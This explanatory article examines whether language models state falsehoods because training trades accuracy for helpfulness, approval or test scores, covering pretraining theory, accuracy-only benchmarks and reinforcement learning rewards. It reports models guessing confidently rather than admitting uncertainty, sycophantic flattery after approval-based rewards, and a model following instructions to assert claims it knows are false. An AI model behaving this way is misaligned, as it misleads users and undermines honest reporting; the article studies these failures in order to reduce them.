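# Do AI models state falsehoods because training trades accuracy for helpfulness, approval or speed?

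## What would it mean for a false answer to be a trained tradeoff?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Most of what they write about familiar subjects is true, but some of it is false yet fluent and specific, with nothing to warn the reader. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The cause matters because a model that lacks a fact needs a source, while one that training has pushed into answering needs different training.

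On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three answered wrongly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange whose initials are not PGGB. The letters can stand for PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics tool that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) developed in *Building pangenome graphs*, or for the Production Guild of Great Britain, which Kalai and colleagues show in a diagram. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked which field the user had in mind.

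A model might give such a reply for at least three reasons. It may never have learned the fact. It may have guessed among several candidate answers, none clearly more probable than the others. Or it may have learned the fact well enough to state it at other times, but said something else this time. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) divides hallucinations in nearly the same way.

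A model can also give a false answer when it knows the right one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six replies contained it, and as missing if none did. They then asked about the known facts again with different prompts. Even with a prompt that called for entirely factual and precise answers, the models got 4 to 12 percent of them wrong. With a prompt that opened with three false question-and-answer pairs, they got 11 to 24 percent wrong. One model named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt but the Arctic fox under the one that asked for precision. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 1 to 3 percent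 of the errors on missing facts.

A newer study makes it harder to separate slips from guesses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small open models had got wrong and asked them again in about ten other wordings, with varied instructions and settings. For 62 percent of the wrong answers, at least one variant drew the right answer. Another 36 percent stayed confidently wrong under every variant. For the remaining 2 percent, no variant drew the right answer, but at least one drew an admission of doubt. On a typical question in the 62 percent group, only 13 to 17 percent of the rewordings worked, which looks more like choosing among candidate answers than securely knowing the fact.

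Models can also contradict what they know on request. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model follows system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. Because these falsehoods are not memory errors, a developer would look for their cause in a different part of training.

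### How training shapes an answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In doing so, it picks up grammar, style and many facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that the sentences are not labeled true or false. The model therefore learns what text tends to look like and learns about truth only indirectly.

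Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model to imitate good replies written by people or by existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. One common source of reward is a reward model, a second model trained on human choices between answers to score new ones in the raters' place. Training against such a score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

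OpenAI notes that the relative weight of the signals shapes the result, and a small invented calculation shows how much can hang on it. Suppose there are two signals. The correctness signal gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The approval signal gives 0.8 for a confident answer, right or wrong, and 0.2 for "I don't know". Let *w* be the weight of approval relative to correctness, and take a question on which the model has a 30 percent chance of being right:

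- A confident answer earns on average 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.8*w*, which is 0.8*w* − 0.4.
- "I don't know" earns 0.2*w*.

The confident answer earns more reward whenever *w* is above two thirds. At a weight of one half, training favours admitting ignorance, while at a weight of one it favours the confident answer, even though that answer will be wrong seven times in ten. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, and nobody rewarded a falsehood for being false. OpenAI partly attributed the flattery of its April 2025 GPT‑4o update to a broadly similar shift, after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

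### Accuracy, errors and confidence

On a test where each question has one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Accuracy here always means the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly. These two shares and the share of abstentions add up to 100 percent, so accuracy and the error rate can both rise if abstentions fall. Anthropic found this when it compared two recent Claude models on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

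Published "hallucination rates" need careful reading because some are not calculated over all questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that on the company's 6,000-question benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, while xAI's Grok 4 had 39 percent and 64 percent. Measured over all questions, Gemini's error rate was about 41 percent (88 percent of the 47 percent it failed to get right) and Grok 4's was about 39 percent, a gap of about two points rather than 24.

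Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues use, it should rain on about 70 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors, and one that answered every question wrongly with zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration helps a model abstain on the right questions, but confidence is not always a reliable guide. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models that give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly.

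Sycophancy is sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter users. When a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the error is sycophantic if the model dropped the right year to agree with a user who insisted on the wrong one, but not if the user had expressed no view.

### Three tests

A false answer counts as the product of a trained tradeoff if it passes all of these tests:

1. **Availability.** The model could have avoided the falsehood by abstaining, hedging or checking.
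2. **Reward.** Training rewarded the property that displaced accuracy, such as attempting every question or pleasing the user.
3. **Reversal.** Changing that reward lowers errors, at some cost to that property.

The availability test is useful only if the model had some usable sign that it might be wrong, or a tool for looking things up. Otherwise every falsehood counts as avoidable, because the model could always have said "I don't know." When Kim and colleagues added one instruction inviting models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of wrong answers that stayed confidently wrong under every variant fell from 36 percent to 4. Nearly all of the drop came from models expressing uncertainty. The criterion was generous, since a single admission of doubt under any variant was enough to remove a question from the confident group. Still, the result suggests that for most of these errors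 the models could have given a more honest reply but did not do so unprompted.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always prevent a false answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, the preprint introduced by OpenAI's post of the same name, describes giving an open model that instruction and asking for the birthday of one of the preprint's authors. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

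Checking matters most for facts that change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, the chatbots were usually right. But on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A model could not have learned that from text written before July, but a web search would have supplied it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about dubious claims just before it published its own articles on them, and counted 39 major errors in five months. A search may have found no correction for those claims, in which case hedging would have been safer.

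The reward test is about what training rewarded, and a model's behaviour alone is rarely enough to establish that. Mythos 5.1 does well on the availability test, since its predecessor abstained more often on the same kind of question. But we can't tell from the figures whether the change came from a reward for answering or from something else in training. One possible cause is grading by right answers alone, which Kalai and colleagues argue makes a guess worth more than an admission of ignorance. Others are human approval and a preference for short or quick replies.

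The reversal test matters most because it requires an experiment. Ideally, a researcher trains two copies of one pretrained model, changing only the reward, and compares them. Comparing two commercial models would not isolate the reward's effect, since they also differ in size, data and many other ways. If changing the reward leaves the error rate the same, the reward was not the cause. If errors fall and nothing else gets worse, the old reward was a mistake with no offsetting benefit. The result shows a tradeoff only if errors fall and the rewarded property falls too. Even then, it can show that the reward made false answers more common, and hence any one of them more likely, but not that the reward caused a particular false answer. Similarly, a study of smokers can show a raised risk without settling the cause of one patient's illness.

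The PGGB replies probably pass the availability test, since the chatbots could have said "I don't know" or asked about the context. (The paper's note on whether they could search the web is ambiguous.) Three transcripts can't show whether the replies also pass the reward and reversal tests.

### Avoidable and unavoidable tradeoffs

Passing the reversal test shows that training on one reward traded accuracy for something else, but not that training on every reward must. In an invented example, a developer trains four models, asks each the same 100 questions, and has users rate the replies out of 100.

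| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 80 |
| B | 46 | 20 | 34 | 68 |
| C | 44 | 46 | 10 | 66 |
| D | 50 | 18 | 32 | 81 |

If we set D aside for now, the choice between A and B looks like a tradeoff between errors and popularity. B gives 25 fewer wrong answers than A, but it also gives four fewer right ones, and its user rating is 12 points lower. Model C is less accurate than both, makes more errors and has a lower rating, so it is just a poor model and not part of the tradeoff. Anyone who compared only C with A might conclude that popularity and truthfulness go together.

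Model D is as accurate as A, makes fewer errors than B and has the best rating of the four. Perhaps its developer had raters check the facts before scoring, so that a confident error no longer earned approval, and taught the model to follow "I don't know" with advice on where to look. If D can be built, the choice between A and B came from a poorly designed reward. If nothing like D can be built, the tradeoff is unavoidable, because no model could make fewer errors without getting a lower rating.

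In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that improves one thing without worsening anything else. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement over GPT‑5.6 Sol on two properties that usually trade off against each other: handling unsafe requests safely and not refusing harmless ones. So the older model had not reached the limit of what was possible on both together. The comparison doesn't show whether a better reward or a more capable model made the difference.

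Some tradeoffs are unavoidable while the model's knowledge stays fixed. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60 percent sure of its answer to each of ten questions, and nothing distinguishes one question from another. If it answers them all, it can expect six right answers and four wrong ones, and if it abstains, it gets none of either. It cannot give only the right answers because it cannot tell which they are. Changing the reward would not fix this, but a search engine would, by giving the model new information.

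User ratings are different because they depend on who rates, what the raters can check and what the developer asks of them, all of which the developer can change. One working example of D is enough to prove that a tradeoff was avoidable, but failing to build D, even a hundred times, shows only that it is hard.

### What the developer knew

What the developer had in mind is a separate question, which none of the tests covers. A developer may intend the tradeoff, for instance by deciding that a companion app should agree with its users whether or not they are right. It may knowingly accept the tradeoff, releasing the model for the sake of the gain even though it expects extra errors and would rather not have them. Or it may not notice the tradeoff, because nobody measured the errors or nobody connected them with the reward.

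Companies often describe these errors in words that don't show whether they foresaw them. In a paper with four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an "unintended outcome" of training objectives and evaluation incentives. OpenAI writes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that qualities such as being useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects". An effect can be unintended whether the company overlooked it or foresaw it and went ahead.

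If a developer intended the tradeoff, the training targets or the instructions to raters should reflect it. Evidence that a developer knowingly accepted it would be a measurement made before release and a decision to go ahead anyway. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 provides the measurement, which found a rise in wrong answers. This doesn't show that Anthropic accepted a tradeoff, because it would also need to have known that some reward had increased both right and wrong answers.

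Whether a developer knowingly accepts a tradeoff also doesn't depend on whether it was avoidable. One company might knowingly accept an avoidable tradeoff because raters who check facts are slow and expensive, while another might overlook a tradeoff that no reward could have removed. The first company is more to blame, even if both models give the same number of false answers.

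## Which false answers come from pretraining and not from any tradeoff?

Models state falsehoods after pretraining alone, before any training to please users or pass benchmarks. They copy some of these from their training data, since any large body of text contains mistakes and half-truths. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-trained model would produce false statements even if every sentence it learned from were true. The errors their proof covers do not depend on a developer trading accuracy for something else.

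### From generating to judging

The proof links generating text to an easier task, answering yes or no to the question "Is this response valid?" Imagine a test made of plausible statements. Half come from the error-free source of the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If E is the number of plausible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

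error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- The **error rate** is the share of the model's own output that contains a falsehood.
- The **misclassification rate** is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly.
- **V/E** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. For a birthday it is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and 364 dates are wrong.
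- **δ** (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. They make up some share of the model's output and some share of real text, and δ is the difference between those shares.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. An error that the model accepts as valid makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. Valid statements that the model rejects come from the half of the test drawn from real text, so twice their share of the test is the share of real text that the model rates below the threshold. If δ is small, about the same share of the model's own output is below the threshold. That output includes at most V valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so little of it can be valid and the rest must be false.

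If a person's birthday was not in the training text, a model with no other evidence gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

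### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate, from the training text alone, how often a model will face a question like that. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that occurred exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. The next birthday statement from the same source then has about a 20 percent chance of being about someone new, and the model can't work out that person's birthday from other people's. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

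The word "about" covers three corrections. The first is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and the second is δ. The third allows for chance in the sample and equals (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for large bodies of text.

In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that remembers every fact in its training text, including those it saw once, and guesses only about facts missing from that text. Its error rate is still close to the share of facts seen once, because that share estimates how much the text left out. The theorem therefore doesn't require models to get wrong the facts they saw once.

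Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the share seen only once is zero, and so is the lower bound on errors. Models do indeed rarely get capitals wrong. But a bound of zero doesn't guarantee accuracy. Titles of books and articles are also repeated, on authors' web pages and CVs and in other papers, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

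Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem either. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in that text, but the phrase there reflects gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's.

### Why the proof needs calibration

The theorem would be wrong without δ, because a model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. In the birthday example, the source never gives that reply, so the model's δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model that only recites true training text makes no errors either. Its δ is roughly the share of real text it has not seen, which cancels the share of facts seen once. Both models do poorly at pretraining's task of predicting new text.

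Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

Experiments suggest that pretrained models have a related form of calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated when they answered directly, but models trained further as assistants were not. This loss of calibration may be partly superficial. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained with human feedback looked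 badly calibrated, but that adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, largely fixed the problem on several tests.

The theorem allows a model to be truthful and also know its own limits, though it is sometimes misleadingly summed up as "calibrated models must hallucinate". The δ in the theorem measures how far a model's output departs from its training text. An assistant that answers when it knows and abstains when it doesn't would have a large δ, but its confidence could still match how often it is right. The preprint from OpenAI gives a trivial example of a system that never hallucinates: a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else.

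### Errors from poor models

Some errors occur even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. The same preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and models from two other companies did no better, with answers as high as 7. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

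If no setting of a model's parameters lets it sort valid statements from errors, it will misclassify many statements on the validity test and therefore generate many errors. Older trigram models, which chose each word based on the two before it, are the simplest example. After "completely out of", such a model can't use the "She" or "He" that began the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

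### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested an earlier version of the bound, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the share of training records seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

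Errors rose at only half the rate of the once-seen share. The bound allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide and did not check the inequality, so their result supports the direction of the relationship more than its size.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with seven details each, and varied the share of biographies that appeared only once from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Again, models hallucinated less when that share was lower. To test the role of calibration, they held the share at about 28 percent and, in the last third of training, repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times to make the model overconfident about them. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate of the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40 percent. The repetition slightly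 hurt that model's accuracy on direct questions, where its errors levelled off while those of a normally trained copy kept slowly falling. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10 percent. The theory does not explain that difference. These were also small models learning tidy facts in fine-tuning, so we can infer little from the percentages about a commercial chatbot.

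### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Early in post-training, a model learns to imitate sample replies, which may contain facts that are new to it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on new facts teaches models to make things up. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more errors it made on other questions. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy was 43.0 percent if they stopped training at the best point and 38.8 percent if they kept going.

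They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Over all questions, its accuracy was about 36 percent and its error rate about 22 percent, compared with 43 and 57 percent under the original training. This does look like a tradeoff, because training on examples that always gave an answer made accuracy seven points higher and the error rate 35 points higher.

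The model might have picked up a habit of answering whether or not it knew, or the new facts might have damaged the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Using newer open models, they first reproduced the effect. Accuracy on facts the model had known, but that were not in the fine-tuning set, fell by about 15 points, and it did not fall when they left out the unknown facts. Next they taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the lifelike names and by between 0 and 4 points with the codes. A habit of answering should form equally well in both cases, so it would not explain this difference.

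So most of this damage came from interference between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented it by penalizing the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, which cut the loss from 15 points to about 2. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as before, so the error was a side effect of the training method rather than something developers had to accept to get a benefit they wanted.

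The habit of answering is also real, but it shows up in a different kind of test. Kaplan and colleagues measured facts that the model had known, whereas Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, asked for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on the same prompts and varied how many of the factual claims in the sample replies the model already knew. When it knew none or half of those claims, the sources supported about 39 percent of the claims in its biographies, compared with 52 percent when it knew all of them.

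Along with that improvement, refusals rose from 13 to 214 between the half-known and all-known versions, and supported claims fell from 4,268 to 2,679. Unsupported claims fell further, from roughly 6,500 to 2,500. The sample replies also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, and Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model and one dataset. Still, like the "I don't know" experiment, the result suggests that a model learns to go beyond what it knows when its training examples always do so.

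### What the theory leaves open

The theorem about facts seen once assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. In practice, a model can sometimes guess better than chance, for instance by inferring a nationality from a surname. The proof also assumes that the training text contains the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors where it fails. The theory also counts a long biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one that is entirely invented.

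Many errors in today's models concern facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they could not recall 26 to 34 percent of all the facts when answering directly, or 11 to 12 percent when allowed to reason first. Even among facts from the least-visited pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent, but it directly recalled only 63.3 percent of those.

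Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for false answers than it used to be, at least for encyclopedic facts. Models have a good chance of learning what is on Wikipedia, because developers are likely to include it in training and other sites repeat much of it. A model may well never have learned a date that appears only in one local obituary.

The theory is even less conclusive for a finished assistant, because although the inequality holds for any model, post-training can make δ large, and a large δ is compatible with no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist for a different reason, which is that benchmarks reward guessing.

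Pretraining therefore explains all the made-up answers of a model that has had no other training. In an assistant, it explains why the right answer was missing or hard to reach, but usually not why the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Even the miscounts of the letter D changed from one trial to the next, which was a sign that they were unreliable. The clearest candidates for errors without any tradeoff are falsehoods that a model has read so often that it repeats them with full confidence, because nothing would prompt it to abstain.

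## Does grading by right answers teach models to guess?

Students who can't answer an exam question usually guess, because they can't earn a mark by leaving it blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests AI developers care about put language models in the same position. The arithmetic behind this argument is simple and hard to dispute, but it is harder to show that such tests affect how developers train their models and that this training makes the models guess.

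### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a chance *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* points on average. To maximize its score, the model should therefore answer every question, even one where its chance is one in a thousand. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer must be correct and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one has a chance above zero.

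Now suppose an error costs *L* points, while an abstention still earns nothing. Answering then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call *t*. For a model that is 30 percent sure of its answer, the choice looks like this:

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering | Better choice |
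|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

This model should stop guessing when the penalty for an error reaches 3/7 of a point, or about 0.43. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If *t* is 0.75, the model gets 0.75 points by abstaining and an average of 0.3 by guessing.

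No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but assign no numerical scores. Grading by accuracy doesn't follow even that ranking, because it scores a wrong answer the same as no answer.

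A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is roughly right. A model that estimates an 80 percent chance of being right when the true figure is 30 percent will answer at all three penalties in the table, and at penalties of one and three it will lose points on average.

### Two models on the same test

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the last column is the score after subtracting a point for each error.

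| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Score with *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. Its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than the other model's, but its error rate was 56 points higher, so deducting more than about 0.08 of a point per error would reverse the order. With a deduction of one point per error, both models would score lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

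Kalai and colleagues then added a sentence to each question saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini now left 1.5 percent of the questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2, so its lower score in the first run reflected its abstentions and not a lack of knowledge. Its error rate rose to 76.7 percent. The extra answers added 5.8 points of accuracy and 55.9 points of errors, so fewer than one in ten of them were correct. In the first run, GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly, and grading by accuracy had lowered its score for doing so.

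### What popular tests reward

To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of the tests give virtually no credit for saying "I don't know." Those nine include GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions; and SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems on which a model that submits a broken fix scores the same as one that says it can't solve the problem.

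The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore earn some points but fewer than a reply with made-up facts. The ten tests are not a random sample, and one of the four leaderboards is part of a much larger collection where some tests treat "can't be determined" as the correct answer. But developers quote the headline tests when they launch a model.

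In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a related complaint about headline scores. They gave 18 models tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. That gap is more about unreliability than guessing, but single-attempt accuracy hides both.

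Some of the incentives have changed since the 2025 review. The testing company Artificial Analysis now ranks models by an index of nine tests. It grades five of them, which make up half of the index, strictly as pass or fail. But another test, AA-Omniscience, counts for 15 percent of the index, with 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for a low hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not correct).

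Even a five percent weight is enough to discourage guessing on that test. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 30 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40 percent, and the test adds 5 + 3 = 8 points to its index score. If the model guesses on ten of the unanswered questions and gets three right, its accuracy rises to 53 percent, but its hallucination rate rises to 27/47, or 57 percent, and the test adds only about 7.4 points. Guessing on those ten questions would raise the score only if the model got about two in three of them right.

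Another part of the same index, a shortened version of Humanity's Last Exam, still rewards guessing whenever a guess has a chance of being correct. To get its best score on both parts, a model would need information about which grading applied.

### Stating the score in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how errors and abstentions will be scored, as the instruction to guess did for GPT-5-mini. They call a question that does this "open rubric". For example, the question could specify that a wrong answer loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent sure. The same model could then guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere.

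They tested the idea by asking whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and says "I don't know" if they don't. Each cell below shows the percentage without the safeguard, then with it. The error figures follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

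| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | Errors, ordinary question | Accuracy, open rubric with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 |

On ordinary questions, the safeguard cut errors by a third to two thirds but lowered every model's accuracy. Under the open rubric, it no longer lowered accuracy, partly because the safeguard itself had changed. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. They could make that switch only because the question stated the penalty. When the stated penalty was one, the safeguard again let models abstain, and it raised all four scores, for instance from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

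In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They were still overconfident, despite being told the rules. At penalties of three and nine, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Open rubrics also differ from normal use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that sorting replies into correct, wrong and unanswered leaves no place for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1837, but check". The experiment establishes the narrower point that a developer who judged the safeguard by ordinary accuracy would have had a reason to reject it for all four models.

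### The same scoring as a training reward

A test score affects a model only through what its developer does with it. But in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns directly from the same scoring. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics, and the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. In the simplest version, the program gives 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't.

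In a common algorithm called GRPO, which *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose that out of eight attempts at a hard problem, one is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8. The lucky guess scores above that, so training makes replies like it more likely. The "I don't know" replies score the same as the wrong answers, so training discourages both equally. If all eight attempts score zero, training reinforces none of them, so this reward can discourage abstaining but never encourage it.

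Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four small open models, using the same kind of reward but a different algorithm, PPO. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions, telling them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of unanswerable word problems, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave that reply to 30 percent of the problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models ended at 1 percent or less.

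In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, so they run to 69 and the missing number is 7. The altered version omits that detail, so the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 missing. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

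Shi and colleagues then trained copies of the models the same way, except that they replaced 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The Qwen model's refusals on the unanswerable word problems rose from 8 percent to 85 percent, far above their level before any of this training. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable math problems fell by 0 to 7 points, or 3.6 on average.

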